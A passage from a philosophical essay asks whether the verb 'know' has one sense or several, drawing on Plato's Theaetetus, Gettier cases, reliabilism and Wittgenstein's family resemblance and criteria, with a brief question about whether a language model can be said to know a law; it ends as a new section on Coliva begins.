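# Does "know" have one sense or several? Criteria of use and the claim that a machine knows something

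## What it means for "know" to have one sense or several

English speakers use the verb "know" for facts, skills, people and laws of nature. A woman may know that the train has left, know how to swim, know her brother, and know Hooke's law, the rule that a spring's pull is proportional to its stretch. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether the word expresses one concept in all these cases or several.

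Each of the four sentences is checked in a different way. Someone who doubts that she knows the train has left can ask how she found out, and she might answer that she saw it pull away or read the departure board. If the train is still at the platform, she did not know, however good her reasons were. To check whether she knows how to swim, we watch her in the water, and she may be unable to say anything useful about how she does it. Her knowledge of her brother shows over years, when she sees before others do that he is angry, or correctly guesses how he will take bad news. A stranger with a thick file on him would still lack something that she has. To check whether she knows Hooke's law, a teacher might first ask her to state it, but would also want her to work out how far a spring stretches under double the load and to say when the law fails.

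A word can keep the same sense even when people use different checks to decide whether it applies. A jeweller and a haulier weigh things by different means, but "heavy" means the same for both. Philosophers use *criterion* more narrowly than "check", to mean a ground that counts, by the meaning of a word, in favour of applying it in given circumstances. The dispute is over whether "know" has different criteria in different uses and, if so, whether it therefore has different senses.

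### Theaetetus's list

The classic text is Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921). Socrates asks Theaetetus, a young student of mathematics, what knowledge is. Theaetetus answers with examples: geometry and the other subjects he learns from his teacher Theodorus, and cobblery and the other crafts. Socrates calls him generous, "for when you are asked for one thing you give many". Theaetetus has told him what various pieces of knowledge are about, such as making shoes in the case of cobblery, but Socrates asked what makes them knowledge.

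Socrates then imagines someone who asks what clay is and is told about potters' clay, oven makers' clay and brickmakers' clay. The list does not help a person who does not already understand "clay". It is also needlessly long, since one could simply answer that clay is earth mixed with moisture. By the same reasoning, he argues, nobody understands "knowledge of shoes" without knowing what knowledge is, and so nobody who is ignorant of knowledge understands cobblery. Theaetetus accepts this and offers a successful definition of his own from mathematics. He and a friend had divided the whole numbers into two classes and found one formula that covers every member of the first class, defining a square number as the product of two equal factors. Socrates praises this definition and wants one of the same kind for knowledge.

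The list was more mixed than Theaetetus seems to have noticed. As the philosopher Coliva (2025), in *Morphology, Knowledge and understanding. prolegomena to a pluralist manifesto*, observes, geometry is a matter of knowing truths and cobblery a matter of practical knowledge, so Socrates is insisting on a feature that the two have in common. The clay example makes this look easier than it is. Clay has a composition, which a short formula can state, but whether knowledge has anything comparable is the very point at issue, and the dialogue ends without a definition. The complaint about circularity is weaker still. Theaetetus can tell a trained cobbler from a bungler, and could do so before Socrates spoke to him, which is a fair sign that he already understands what it is to know how to make shoes. (Ludwig Wittgenstein, in the 1930s, took Theaetetus's side.)

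### Facts, skills and persons

Epistemology courses commonly begin by dividing knowledge into three kinds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* starts from the same division. *Know-that* is knowledge of a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy. It includes knowing who won the election or whether the shop is open, since a person knows these things by knowing the fact that answers the question. *Know-how* is knowledge that someone shows in doing something, such as playing the piano or making a pie. *Knowledge of persons* is knowledge of someone or of their character, as distinct from knowledge of facts about them. Philosophers often treat it as one case of acquaintance, which also includes knowing pets and cities. Russell, in *Problems of Philosophy*, divided knowledge more coarsely, into knowledge of things and knowledge of truths.

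Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) made the distinction between know-how and know-that prominent. *Knowing How* (Cath 2019) separates two claims in the tradition Ryle began, the negative claim that know-how is not any kind of know-that and the positive claim that it is some kind of ability, or a complex disposition to act. An example supports the negative claim. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it and so knows a truth about how to swim, but she might still drown if someone threw her into the pool. Philosophers who want to reduce know-how to know-that have to explain what is missing from her knowledge of that truth.

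"Knows Hooke's law" fits badly into the scheme. It has the same grammar as "knows her brother", with a noun after the verb, but the law is a truth about springs. And a student who could recite that truth but do nothing with it would get little credit for knowing the law.

German speakers use three verbs where English speakers use "know". *Wissen* mostly takes facts, *kennen* takes people, places and things, and *können* takes skills, so *sie kann schwimmen* means that she can swim or knows how to. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that *wissen wie*, the literal translation of "knowing how", is the wrong phrase for this skill. It fits a beginner who has learnt the way to swim but cannot yet do it. German speakers also say that a student who has mastered Hooke's law *kennt* it, just as she *kennt* her brother, although the law is a truth. French speakers divide the uses differently,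 with *savoir* for swimming as well as for facts, and *connaître* for people.

A language can lack a single word for all these cases, but that doesn't show that the English word "know" has three meanings. French speakers distinguish a *fleuve*, which runs to the sea, from a *rivière*, which usually joins another river, and nobody concludes from this that the English word "river" is ambiguous.

### Justified true belief and its rivals

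Most attempts to define knowledge since the middle of the twentieth century have dealt only with know-that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes their aim as finding conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for knowing a fact. In the best-known proposal, a person knows that P exactly when P is true, the person believes that P, and the person has justification for the belief.

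Each condition has a reason. Nobody knows that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't prime. On the usual view, nobody knows something they don't believe. And a man who is sure, with no basis, that a coin will land tails doesn't know it will, even if it does. Philosophers often call this the traditional analysis, though the encyclopedia's entry describes that label as something of a convenient fiction, since it was mainly critics of the analysis who spelled it out.

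Colin Radford argued against the belief condition in 1966 with the case of Albert, who takes a quiz on English history. Albert thinks he is guessing when he answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he gets this and most of the other questions right, evidently because he still remembers answers he once learnt. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Blake Myers-Schutz and Eric Schwitzgebel later found evidence that many ordinary speakers judge such cases the same way. Defenders of the condition reply that Albert tacitly believes the date, or else that he is too unsure of his answer for it to express knowledge.

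A more damaging attack came from Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of both facts. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he is justified in believing it, given Gettier's assumptions that a person can be justified in believing something false and that justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from that belief. Yet Smith does not know that the conclusion is true, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket and not on the coins in his own, which make it true.

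Such cases are much older than the paper. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, walks to the spot and by luck finds water under a rock. German translations of Gettier use *weiß, dass* for "knows that", and the puzzle about Smith is just as hard with *wissen* as with "know", so the difficulty doesn't come from confusing knowledge of facts with knowledge of skills or people.

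Some philosophers responded by replacing justification with reliability. According to *reliabilism* about knowledge, a person knows that P when P is true, the person believes it, and the belief comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to yield a high proportion of true beliefs, as good eyesight in daylight does and guessing does not. The person need not be able to defend the belief or even know where it came from. Fred Dretske considered it an advantage of such a view that it allows animals to have knowledge. The view also allows knowledge to the chicken-sexer, a stock example in this literature, who sorts male chicks from female with great accuracy but has no idea how.

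Even a reliably formed belief can be true by luck, which is a problem for reliabilism. Suppose Henry drives through a county where, unknown to him, someone has lined the road with fake barn fronts that look exactly like barns. He happens to look at the only real barn in the county and correctly believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is reliable and a real barn caused his belief, but many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn.

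Ernest Sosa recognises two grades of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* is reliably true belief. In his later work he calls it apt belief, which is true because the believer has exercised a competence, as an arrow may hit the target through the archer's skill rather than a lucky gust. *Reflective knowledge* is belief whose reliability the knower also grasps. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, Jonathan Ichikawa and Matthias Steup describe it as the more ambitious state. The chicken-sexer has animal knowledge of the chick's sex but seems to lack reflective knowledge of it. In a 2007 footnote that appears in *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa sorted the problem cases the same way: Smith lacks even animal knowledge, whereas Henry arguably lacks only reflective knowledge. Anyone certain that Henry does not know about the barn in any sense will find that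 verdict too generous.

Other philosophers have looked for a second, less demanding sense of "know". John Hawthorne asks how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. A teacher would count those who write "Vienna" without asking about their justification. If that count is literally correct, "know" has a lightweight sense that requires only true belief, alongside a stricter one. But the teacher may instead be speaking loosely, as people do when they call a nearly empty room empty. The example alone fits both readings.

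### Five answers

The positions in this dispute come to five, and an ordinary word illustrates each.

- *Ambiguity*: one word has separate meanings, as "bank" has for a financial institution and for the side of a river. If "know" were like this, it would be an accident that English speakers use one word for facts and for swimming, and the linguist's tests for ambiguity ought to bring the accident to light.
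- *Polysemy*: one word has several related meanings. A person, a bottle and a river each have a "mouth", and a dictionary numbers the meanings separately under one entry because anyone can see how they connect. On this view there are several senses of "know", together with some explanation of what joins them.
- *Family resemblance*: one concept covers cases that resemble one another in overlapping ways, with no feature that all of them need share. Coliva uses games as her example. Tennis and solitaire both have winning and losing, and a child can play with dolls alone, as an adult plays solitaire alone, but tennis and dolls have neither of these features in common. Ben-Yami (2015), in *Vagueness and Family Resemblance*, argues that a word of this sort is neither ambiguous nor polysemous, because the web of resemblances can still make up one unified concept.
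- *One sense with shifting standards*: the meaning stays fixed and the situation sets the bar, as with "tall". A tall six-year-old is shorter than most adults. On this view, which philosophers call context-sensitivity, a glance at the departure board may be enough for knowing that the train has left in casual talk, and too little in an inquiry into an accident.
- *One sense with fixed standards*: a single set of conditions settles every case for every speaker. Theaetetus's square numbers are like this. Sixteen is square and seventeen is not, whoever is asking and whatever hangs on it.

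These claims about the word are distinct from claims about knowledge. *Monism* about knowledge is the view that one account fits all cases of it, and *pluralism* is the view that different cases need different accounts. Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge, but that alone does not give "know" two meanings. Ben-Yami similarly notes that dividing natural numbers into even and odd does not make the concept of a natural number any less unified. But if pluralists give each kind of knowledge its own definition and the definitions have nothing in common, then, as Coliva warns, they cannot explain why all the kinds count as knowledge, and "know" has unrelated meanings, as "bank" does.

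The choice among the five affects how we should understand disagreements about knowledge. Suppose one observer holds that the chicken-sexer knows the chick is male, and another denies it because she can give no reason. If the standards are fixed, one of them is wrong. If the standards shift, each may be speaking truly in a different conversation, and if the word has two meanings, the observers may not be disagreeing at all. Coliva, who favours family resemblance, holds that in many uses people grant knowledge to anyone who gets things right by a reliable method, and that in many others they also require an understanding of why the belief is correct. The example of Henry and his barn would then count only against applying reliabilism to every case of knowledge. This position is attractive, but a theory that can be narrowed whenever it meets a counterexample is hard to refute, so a pluralist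 needs to explain which criteria belong to which uses.

The same question arises for a *language model*, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. If "know" has a single fixed sense, a language model knows Hooke's law only if it meets the same conditions a student has to meet. If the criteria vary from use to use, anyone who claims that the model knows the law still has to say which criteria it meets.

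## How one concept can cover cases with no common feature

Wittgenstein thought Theaetetus's list of kinds of knowledge was a better answer than the single definition Socrates wanted. In notes dictated for the Viennese philosopher Moritz Schlick, probably in December 1932 according to Ben-Yami, he described his standpoint as the antithesis of Socrates's in Plato's dialogues. If asked what knowledge is, he would list instances and add "and similar things". He said nobody would discover a constituent that all the instances share, "since none exists".

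Wittgenstein opens the *Blue Book* (1933–34) by asking what the meaning of a word is, and he proposes to start with what an explanation of a word's meaning looks like. He later objects that philosophers who look for an element common to all uses of a general term dismiss the concrete cases, which alone could have helped them understand how people use the term. His example is Socrates, who would not accept a list of cases of knowledge even as a preliminary answer to the question of what knowledge is.

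Klagge (2022), in *Wittgenstein vs. Socrates*, adds a general reason to doubt that every concept has the kind of essence Socrates wanted. A definition explains one word by means of others, so if every word needed a definition, the explanations would be circular or never end. People must therefore learn some words without definitions, but this doesn't show that "knowledge" is one of them. Even a word learned from examples can apply to things with a common feature, since children learn "red" from samples and red things share a colour.

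### Games, numbers and the thread

The best-known statement of Wittgenstein's view is in sections 65 to 71 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. An imagined critic complains that he has described many "language-games", small activities in which people use words, without saying what makes them all language. He replies that they have no one thing in common that makes us use the same word for all of them, but are related in many different ways.

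Wittgenstein then asks the reader to consider board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games, and to look for a common feature instead of assuming that there must be one. Ben-Yami shows that several obvious candidates fail, adding some examples of his own. Games need not be entertaining, and plenty of entertaining activities are not games. Solitaire and matkot, an Israeli game, involve no competition. Games can also have a purpose outside themselves, as when teachers use them in class. Wittgenstein says the reader will find a network of similarities that overlap and criss-cross, like those among relatives, some of whom share a build, others a gait or a temperament. He calls these similarities *family resemblances*.

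Wittgenstein suggests that numbers form a family too. We call something a number perhaps because it is directly related to several things that people already call numbers, and through these it is indirectly related to others. Fractions are related to whole numbers in this way, and complex numbers to real numbers. He compares extending the concept to spinning a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although no single fibre runs through its whole length.

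To explain what a game is, we would describe some games and add that these "and similar things" are games. Wittgenstein denies that this explanation stands in for a definition that we know but cannot put into words. We do not know the boundaries of the concept because nobody has drawn any. The logician Gottlob Frege had held that a concept without a sharp boundary is not a concept, just as an area without a boundary is not an area. Wittgenstein replies that someone can point at the ground and say "Stay roughly here", and the instruction works without a boundary line.

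### From tennis to dolls

A table of Coliva's three games shows how the resemblances hold a concept together.

| Game | Has winning and losing | Played alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | yes | no |
| Solitaire | yes | yes |
| Playing with dolls | no | yes |

Neither feature in the table is common to every case. Solitaire shares one feature with tennis and another with dolls, but tennis and dolls have no feature in common. A case that connects two others in this way is an *intermediate link*. Someone who compared only tennis and dolls might wonder why both are games.

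All three are activities, but games share that feature with everything else people do, so it cannot explain why we call them games. Coliva tells readers who object to her examples to substitute their own. The pattern matters more than the particular examples, and Wittgenstein's collaborator Friedrich Waismann described it by saying that perhaps any two games are connected only "by intermediate links".

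Waismann associated this way of thinking with Goethe's *Metamorphosis of Plants* (1790). Goethe held that the organs of a plant are modified leaves. A leaf and a stamen look very different, but laying out the stages between them shows how they are related. Coliva points out that Goethe took such similarities to be in the plants themselves, whereas Wittgenstein and Waismann applied the method to concepts.

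Readers often mistake this structure for a *cluster definition*, which requires a thing to have most of the features on a list. A much-cited diagram by the philosopher Renford Bambrough, from a 1960 paper that Hommen (2025), in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*, partly defends, encourages the mistake. Bambrough imagined five objects and five features, A to E:

| Object | Features |
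|---|---|
| e | A B C D |
| d | A B C E |
| c | A B D E |
| b | A C D E |
| a | B C D E |

Each object lacks a different feature, so none of the five features belongs to all the objects. Any two objects still share three features, and the whole group fits the simple rule that a member must have at least four of the five. No such rule covers both tennis and dolls. On Coliva's account, a member needs only to share some feature with one other member, and it may share a different feature, or none, with the rest.

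Some philosophers look instead for a minimal core, a very general formal feature that every instance shares. Coliva doubts that this can work for concepts like these. A feature general enough for every instance to share is probably too general to distinguish those instances from other things. If someone did find a core that distinguished them, it would be the definition that Socrates asked for.

One could also join the features with "or" and count the result as a common feature, since every game has winning and losing, or is played alone, or has some other feature on the list. Wittgenstein dismissed this as playing with words, since one might as well say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres. Coliva notes that the proposal also fails as a definition, because it covers things that are not games, such as wars, which have winners and losers, and keeping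 a diary, which people do alone.

Prototype theory is closer to Wittgenstein in spirit. In 1975 the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis proposed that a thing belongs to a category through its similarity to the category's central cases. A robin, for example, is a more central bird than a penguin. According to Al Zoubi (2016), in *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts*, Rosch found that people sorted the items in a category by overlapping similarities rather than by one attribute they all shared. Ben-Yami is less convinced, because Rosch asked people how good an example each item was, and concepts with strict definitions also have better and worse examples. Four seems a more typical even number than 17,101,962, though both are even by the same definition. In his view, people have to explain a family-resemblance concept by giving instances, whether or not some instances are more typical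 than others. Coliva's chain has no central case either. Solitaire connects tennis with dolls, but resembling solitaire in particular is not what makes either of them a game.

### Why war is not a game

War has winners and losers, and nobody fights one alone, so it has exactly the features that tennis has in Coliva's table. She adds that keeping a diary matches playing with dolls, and investing in the stock market matches solitaire. Every row of the table therefore fits something that is not a game. A longer list of features would not obviously help. Prien (2004), in *Family Resemblances*, observes that going for a walk is like football in that it exercises the body, is recreation and serves no useful end. Yet a walk is not a game. Since anything resembles anything else in some way, resemblance alone would bring everything under every concept. This is the most serious objection to Wittgenstein's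 account, known as the problem of wide-open texture.

Prien finds no awareness of the problem in the *Investigations*, but Wittgenstein had seen it earlier. Kuusela's *Wittgenstein and the unity of good* cites a manuscript from the early 1930s in which Wittgenstein considers the point that there are transitions from anything to anything, and says that by knowledge we mean "such and such procedures and similar ones". Kuusela reads him as assuming that speakers grasp which similarities are relevant.

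Other commentators also reply that only relevant similarities count. But winning and losing are surely relevant to games, as Al Zoubi points out, and they are common in wars and competitions for jobs. Anyone who appeals to relevance still has to say what makes a similarity relevant.

Ben-Yami answers that people introduce concepts together, dividing up a field with contrasting words such as "game" and "war" or "playing" and "quarrelling". Treating these as different also sets a boundary between them, though a vague one. This explains how war can be very like tennis and still not be a game. It helps less with diaries, since nobody learns "keeping a diary" as a contrast to "playing". Ben-Yami also does not explain why the boundary is where it is, when people could have grouped tennis with war as contests and left out playing with dolls.

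Coliva grants that a family-resemblance concept could in principle spread to anything, but says that in practice people extend it only as their needs and purposes require. She suggests that we don't normally count wars as games, presumably because wars inevitably kill people. But Russian roulette is a game and can also kill people, so harmlessness cannot be a condition that every game must meet. At most, it is a reason for calling something a game in some contexts.

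Bambrough gives an example that makes the appeal to purposes more convincing. He imagines South Sea islanders who give one name to trees of several species, and who call a clump of a single species a mixed plantation. This looks perverse to a botanist, but the islanders may be sorting trees by their use for building boats or houses, so that height, thickness and maturity matter more to them than species. Someone who knew this purpose could predict how they would classify the next tree. Coliva identifies no purpose that would similarly let us predict that Russian roulette is a game and war is not. Rosch looked for the missing factor in the psychological principles that guide how people form categories, where experiments could at least find it.

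Prien turns to the history of words. On his reading, similarity is necessary but not sufficient for extending a concept. He imagines mathematicians who know only the real numbers, which they can arrange on a line from smaller to greater, and who then discover the complex numbers, which they can arrange only on a plane. Complex numbers break a rule for using the word "number" and fit no other concept, so the mathematicians have to change their classification. They extend "number" because complex numbers are like the numbers they already have in some ways, such as that they can be added and multiplied. On this account, similarity determines which concept people extend, but they extend one because they need to classify something new. People already have a word for war, so they don't need to call it a game even if it resembles tennis.

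This account is plausible for complex numbers but has gaps as a general reply. Prien himself concedes that mathematicians could have coined a new word, and a new thing may resemble the instances of several concepts equally well. Al Zoubi objects that the historical account describes what happened without explaining how people managed to discriminate so finely, and that it confirms the critic's suspicion that similarity alone cannot be decisive. Prien also admits that the claim he attributes to Wittgenstein is empirical and philosophically uninteresting. He thinks Wittgenstein made it only to show the critic what kind of answer the question "Why do we call all games 'games'?" could sensibly have.

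Another response is to deny that things belong to a family because they resemble its members. Gert (1995), in *Family resemblances and criteria*, notes that the Churchills look alike because they are related, not the other way around. She suggests that resemblances are excellent but fallible evidence that a term applies. On this view, war could resemble games without being one, just as a stranger could look like a Churchill. Birth or marriage makes someone a Churchill, but Gert's comparison leaves open what makes something a game.

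Bambrough eventually answered that games have in common only that they are games. His critic Nicholas Griffin found this either obscure or trivial. Hommen defends it by arguing that games share a playful nature which nobody can analyse into further features. He says that people use real money both in poker and in buying shares, but they use it playfully only in poker. This answers the objection but readmits a common feature, which we can describe only with the word "game" or a closely related word.

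Something besides resemblance must therefore limit a concept, but none of these writers gives a general account of what it is. If knowledge is a family-resemblance concept, a new case, such as a machine's, may resemble a familiar case of knowing without being knowledge.

### One concept or many meanings

Ben-Yami denies that the chain from tennis to dolls makes "game" ambiguous, because the resemblances connect the cases as fibres connect the two ends of a thread. In a manuscript that Kuusela quotes, Wittgenstein wrote that "game", unlike "bank", does not have several independent meanings, because there are many transitions between the procedures we call games. A person can understand what a savings bank is without knowing about rivers, and no series of intermediate cases connects a savings bank to a river bank.

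Family resemblance is harder to distinguish from polysemy, since the meanings of "mouth" are connected too. Kuusela draws on G. H. von Wright, who noted that explanations by analogy assume a primary sense. A sea is deep in the primary sense, and a person is deep in thought by extension from it. A river's mouth is likewise called that by extension from an animal's mouth. Tennis and solitaire are both games, but neither is called a game by extension from the other. This difference separates family resemblance only from polysemy that has a central, primary sense.

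Wittgenstein's wording is inconsistent about whether such a word has one meaning or several. In section 77 of the *Investigations* he says that a word like "good" must have "a family of meanings", which sounds like polysemy. But when he asks whether "understanding" has two different meanings, he says he would rather say that its kinds of use together make up its meaning and his concept of understanding. Ben-Yami defends the unity of the concept, and the passage about understanding supports him.

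### What Wittgenstein denied

Commentators disagree about whether Wittgenstein denied that games have a common feature or only that such a feature would matter. The notes for Schlick contain a flat denial that all cases of knowledge have a common feature. His wording in the later *Investigations* is more careful. Ben-Yami stresses that Wittgenstein says there is no one thing in common *which makes us use* the same word, which leaves room for a common feature unrelated to our use of the word. Ben-Yami still thinks that anyone who examines the cases must conclude that often there is no common feature at all.

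Kuusela favours a still weaker claim, that there could be concepts without a common defining feature. In the manuscript from the early 1930s, Wittgenstein writes only that there is "probably" no characteristic common to all games, and that even if every member of a family did share a feature, that feature need not define the concept. According to Kuusela, Wittgenstein needed only the possibility of such concepts, because he aimed to change how philosophers clarify concepts. He wanted philosophers who fail to find a definition to consider that there might not be one, instead of looking harder for it as they usually do.

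Hommen, by contrast, thinks Wittgenstein accepted that games have an essence and denied only that speakers need to be able to state it. On his reading, speakers recognise the likeness between games directly, as we may see that two people are related without being able to say how they resemble each other. But Hommen relies heavily on Wittgenstein's remarks about colours and about seeing one thing as another, and he acknowledges that Wittgenstein never explicitly connected seeing one thing as another with family resemblance.

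If every case of knowledge turned out to involve getting something right, the statement in the notes for Schlick would be false. The weaker claim would still hold unless this feature also explained why we speak of knowledge in all those cases. It could hardly do so alone, since a lucky guesser also gets something right.

### Other concepts without a single definition

Not every concept that lacks a definition is a family-resemblance concept. Kuusela points out that Wittgenstein discusses several quite different cases in the same part of the *Investigations*. Someone who uses the name "Moses" might explain it as the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt, or as the man whom Pharaoh's daughter adopted. If one description proved false, the speaker could fall back on the other. Both descriptions support a single name, but resemblance does not connect them, because leading a people is not similar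 to being an adopted child. "Pain" has another kind of unity. People use the word both to express their own pain and to describe other people's, and these two uses belong to one concept without being a family of similar cases.

A concept can be vague without depending on many kinds of resemblance. In Ben-Yami's example, some shades are on the border between red and orange, but people apply "red" by comparing things with samples. Waismann distinguished vagueness from *open texture*, the possibility that something will turn up that the existing use of a word does not provide for. For example, the rules of tennis do not limit how high a player may throw the ball, so if players began throwing it a hundred metres up, they would need a new rule. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remove vagueness, but that no rule could anticipate every new possibility. He did not confuse open texture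 with the problem of wide-open texture, in which resemblance seems to let too much into a concept.

Family-resemblance concepts typically have open texture, since new members can join by new resemblances, but other concepts can have it too. Ben-Yami remarks that even "mother" may have it, now that one woman can supply the egg and another carry the child. So to establish that knowledge is a family-resemblance concept, a philosopher has to set out different uses of "know" and find the similarities that connect them. Pointing to failed definitions, borderline cases or unforeseen cases is not enough.

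## How the criteria for "know" change from use to use

Wittgenstein describes the different uses of "know" by asking what people accept as grounds for applying the word in each. He divides such grounds into *criteria* and *symptoms*. Suppose, for example, that doctors use "angina", here the name of a throat infection, to mean an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. If a doctor says that a man has angina because she found the bacillus in his blood, she is giving a criterion, since the bacillus is part of what the word means. If she points to his inflamed throat instead, she is giving a symptom, because doctors have learnt from experience that an inflamed throat and the bacillus go together.

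Hertzberg's *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* gives a simpler example from football. The criterion of a goal is that the ball crosses the goal line while in play. Someone outside the stadium can tell from the crowd's roar that the home team has scored, but "goal" doesn't mean "something that makes a crowd roar".

The line between criteria and symptoms can move. Hertzberg notes that people used to count someone as dead when the heart had stopped, but in some countries the law now goes by the state of the brain. Doctors use the names of many diseases without deciding which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and Wittgenstein did not think this had to be a fault.

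Hertzberg thinks commentators have relied too heavily on the *Blue Book* to explain what Wittgenstein meant by a criterion. He counts forty-one remarks in the *Philosophical Investigations* that contain the word "criterion", thirty-nine of them about things we attribute to people, such as sensations, understanding and abilities. In about half of the forty-one, Wittgenstein only asks what the criterion would be, and often leaves the reader to answer.

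The angina example is also misleading because its criterion is conclusive, and criteria for what people feel or know seldom are. A man with an inflammation from that bacillus has angina by definition, so no further discovery could show that he hasn't. Children learn the word "toothache" partly from seeing people hold their cheeks, which makes the gesture a criterion and not just a symptom. The gesture is a good ground for saying that someone has toothache, but the circumstances can defeat it, as when an actor without toothache holds his cheek on stage. Gert takes the same view of the criteria for psychological words in *Family resemblances and criteria*. One could insist that the actor only seems to meet the criterion, but a spectator would still have to find out that he was acting.

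### Knowing and saying

In section 78 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks the reader to compare knowing and saying in three cases: how many feet high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. If a man claims to know the height of Mont Blanc but cannot give a figure, we doubt that he knows it. But we don't expect him to describe the sound of a clarinet, only to recognise it when he hears it or tell it from an oboe. Wittgenstein remarks that anyone surprised that we can know something and not be able to say it is perhaps thinking of a case like the mountain, and certainly not of one like the clarinet.

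The word "game" falls somewhere between. Someone who knows how to use it can explain it, though with examples and not with a definition.

The three phrases have the same grammatical form, "know" followed by an indirect question, so we can't tell from their grammar whether to ask the man for a figure, an explanation or a correct reaction to a sound.

### The pupil who continues a series

Sections 143 to 155 are about how we tell that someone has grasped a rule. A pupil is learning to write the whole numbers in order. The teacher guides his hand at first, but he can go on only if he starts to write the numbers by himself. He may put them down at random, or he may make a systematic mistake such as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, in which case we are almost tempted to say that he has understood the wrong thing. Once he regularly writes 0 to 9 correctly, the teacher shows him how the digits recur in the units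 and the tens, and he carries on alone. At some point she can say that he has mastered the system, but Wittgenstein denies that anyone can state how far he must get first.

An imagined critic objects that the pupil's understanding is a state from which the correct numbers come, and that writing numbers up to some point only applies it. Wittgenstein suspects that the critic is thinking of someone who derives a series from an algebraic formula. But people can apply a formula in more than one way, so even if the pupil had one in mind, we would still have to see what he did with it. Wittgenstein concludes that "the application is still a criterion of understanding".

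In section 149 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers the idea that knowing the alphabet is a state of some apparatus, perhaps the brain, which explains how a child can recite it. He objects that such a state ought to have two separate criteria, how the apparatus is built and what it does. Teachers find out whether children know the alphabet without examining how any such apparatus is built.

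Knowledge can also seem to arrive in an instant. In section 151, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another, B, looks for the rule and then exclaims that he can go on. B may have tried formulas until he found that the *n*th number is *n*² + *n* − 1, which gives 19 for the fourth place and correctly predicts 29 for the fifth. Or he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or he may simply have continued the series, feeling only that it was easy.

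None of these events is the same as B's knowing how to go on, because the formula might occur to someone who did not understand it, and B might continue correctly without thinking of any formula. Wittgenstein answers that the circumstances justify us in saying that B knows. These presumably include B's having learnt algebra. B himself does not infer that he knows from his past performance. But if he then gets stuck, he has to take back his claim, as people do when they say "I thought I knew".

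These examples support the remark in section 150 that the grammar of "knows" is close to that of "can", "is able to" and "understands". Two notes to this part of the text add to the comparison. Someone can have been in pain continuously since yesterday, but it would be odd to say that she has continuously understood a word since then. It would be just as odd to ask whether she knows how to play chess all the time or only while she is making a move. Abilities are similar, since someone who can swim still has that ability while she is asleep. But "knows" and "can" are related, not equivalent. Being able to say how high Mont Blanc is does not amount to knowing it, because someone could guess the right figure.

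### Different criteria for reading

Wittgenstein then turns to a simpler word, "read", hoping to clarify "knows how to go on". He uses "read" to mean saying aloud what is on the page, with or without understanding it, and he includes writing from dictation and playing from a score. Ben-Yami points out that commentators have concentrated on games, although reading is the book's most detailed example of family resemblance.

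We say that a practised reader has read a newspaper aloud if he gets the words right, even if he was thinking about something else and can't say afterwards what it was about. When a beginner gets a word right by guessing from the context, or because he half remembers the page, his teacher says he isn't really reading. Yet the same thing may go on in both their minds when they say the word. The teacher wants to know whether the beginner worked the word out from the letters, which nobody normally asks about the practised reader.

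Wittgenstein says that when we suppose different mechanisms are at work in the brains of people who can read and people who cannot, we are offering a hypothesis to explain what we observe. He imagines a trainer who teaches people to say written words aloud. One pupil gets a word roughly right by accident, then gets more and more words right, until the trainer declares that he can read. Wittgenstein argues that it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first, unless someone lays down a rule, for instance that it is the first of the first fifty words he reads correctly in a row. The question would make sense about a machine that turned marks into sounds as a pianola does, because we could say that the machine began to read only after someone had connected certain parts with wires.

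Wittgenstein also argues against making conscious experience the one real criterion of reading, though it looks like a better candidate. A man who wants others to think he can read Russian might learn a sentence by heart and recite it while looking at the page. He knows that he isn't reading, and he has none of the feelings that go with reading. But a drug might give a fluent reader the feeling of reciting from memory while he read aloud a text he had never seen before. Wittgenstein asks whether we would then let his feelings decide that he was not reading, and plainly expects us to say no.

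Wittgenstein concludes that we use "read" for a family of cases, and that "in different circumstances we apply different criteria for a person's reading". Defining reading as deriving the sounds from the letters does not give us a single criterion, because deriving has no sharp boundary either. A pupil who uses a table to turn print into handwriting, looking up each letter as he goes, clearly derives one from the other. He still does so if he always writes the letter one place further on in the table. If he shifts by one more place each time, he is still following a rule, but nobody can say exactly where such rules stop and random writing begins. Wittgenstein compares the search for the essence of deriving to stripping an artichoke of its leaves to find the real artichoke.

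### When several uses make one concept

Wittgenstein refused to split "understanding" into two meanings, although a change in a word's criteria might seem to change its meaning if criteria are part of that meaning. Sections 531 and 532 describe two uses of the word. We understand some sentences, such as most instructions, in the sense that we could replace them with others that say the same, but we understand a line of a poem in a sense in which no other words could replace it. The only reason he gives for not separating these uses is that he wants to apply the word to both.

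He does not treat every word this way. We can replace "is" with an equals sign in "twice two is four" but not in "the rose is red", and he takes this to show that "is" has two meanings. But he also asks why, if the meaning of a word is its use, we should not say that the two uses of "is" make up one meaning. One would like to say, he writes, that it is an accident that one word has both uses. He compares this with games, in which we regard a rule as inessential if we can see no point in it.

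This suggests that a philosopher who wants to unite the uses of "know" should be able to say what we gain by having one word for them. The kinship with "can" and "understand" is not enough, since we have separate words for those. Sections 531 and 532 are about "understanding", and Wittgenstein does not say there that "know" works the same way.

### Coliva's four uses

Coliva applies this approach directly to "I know". Starting from section 78, she distinguishes four uses.

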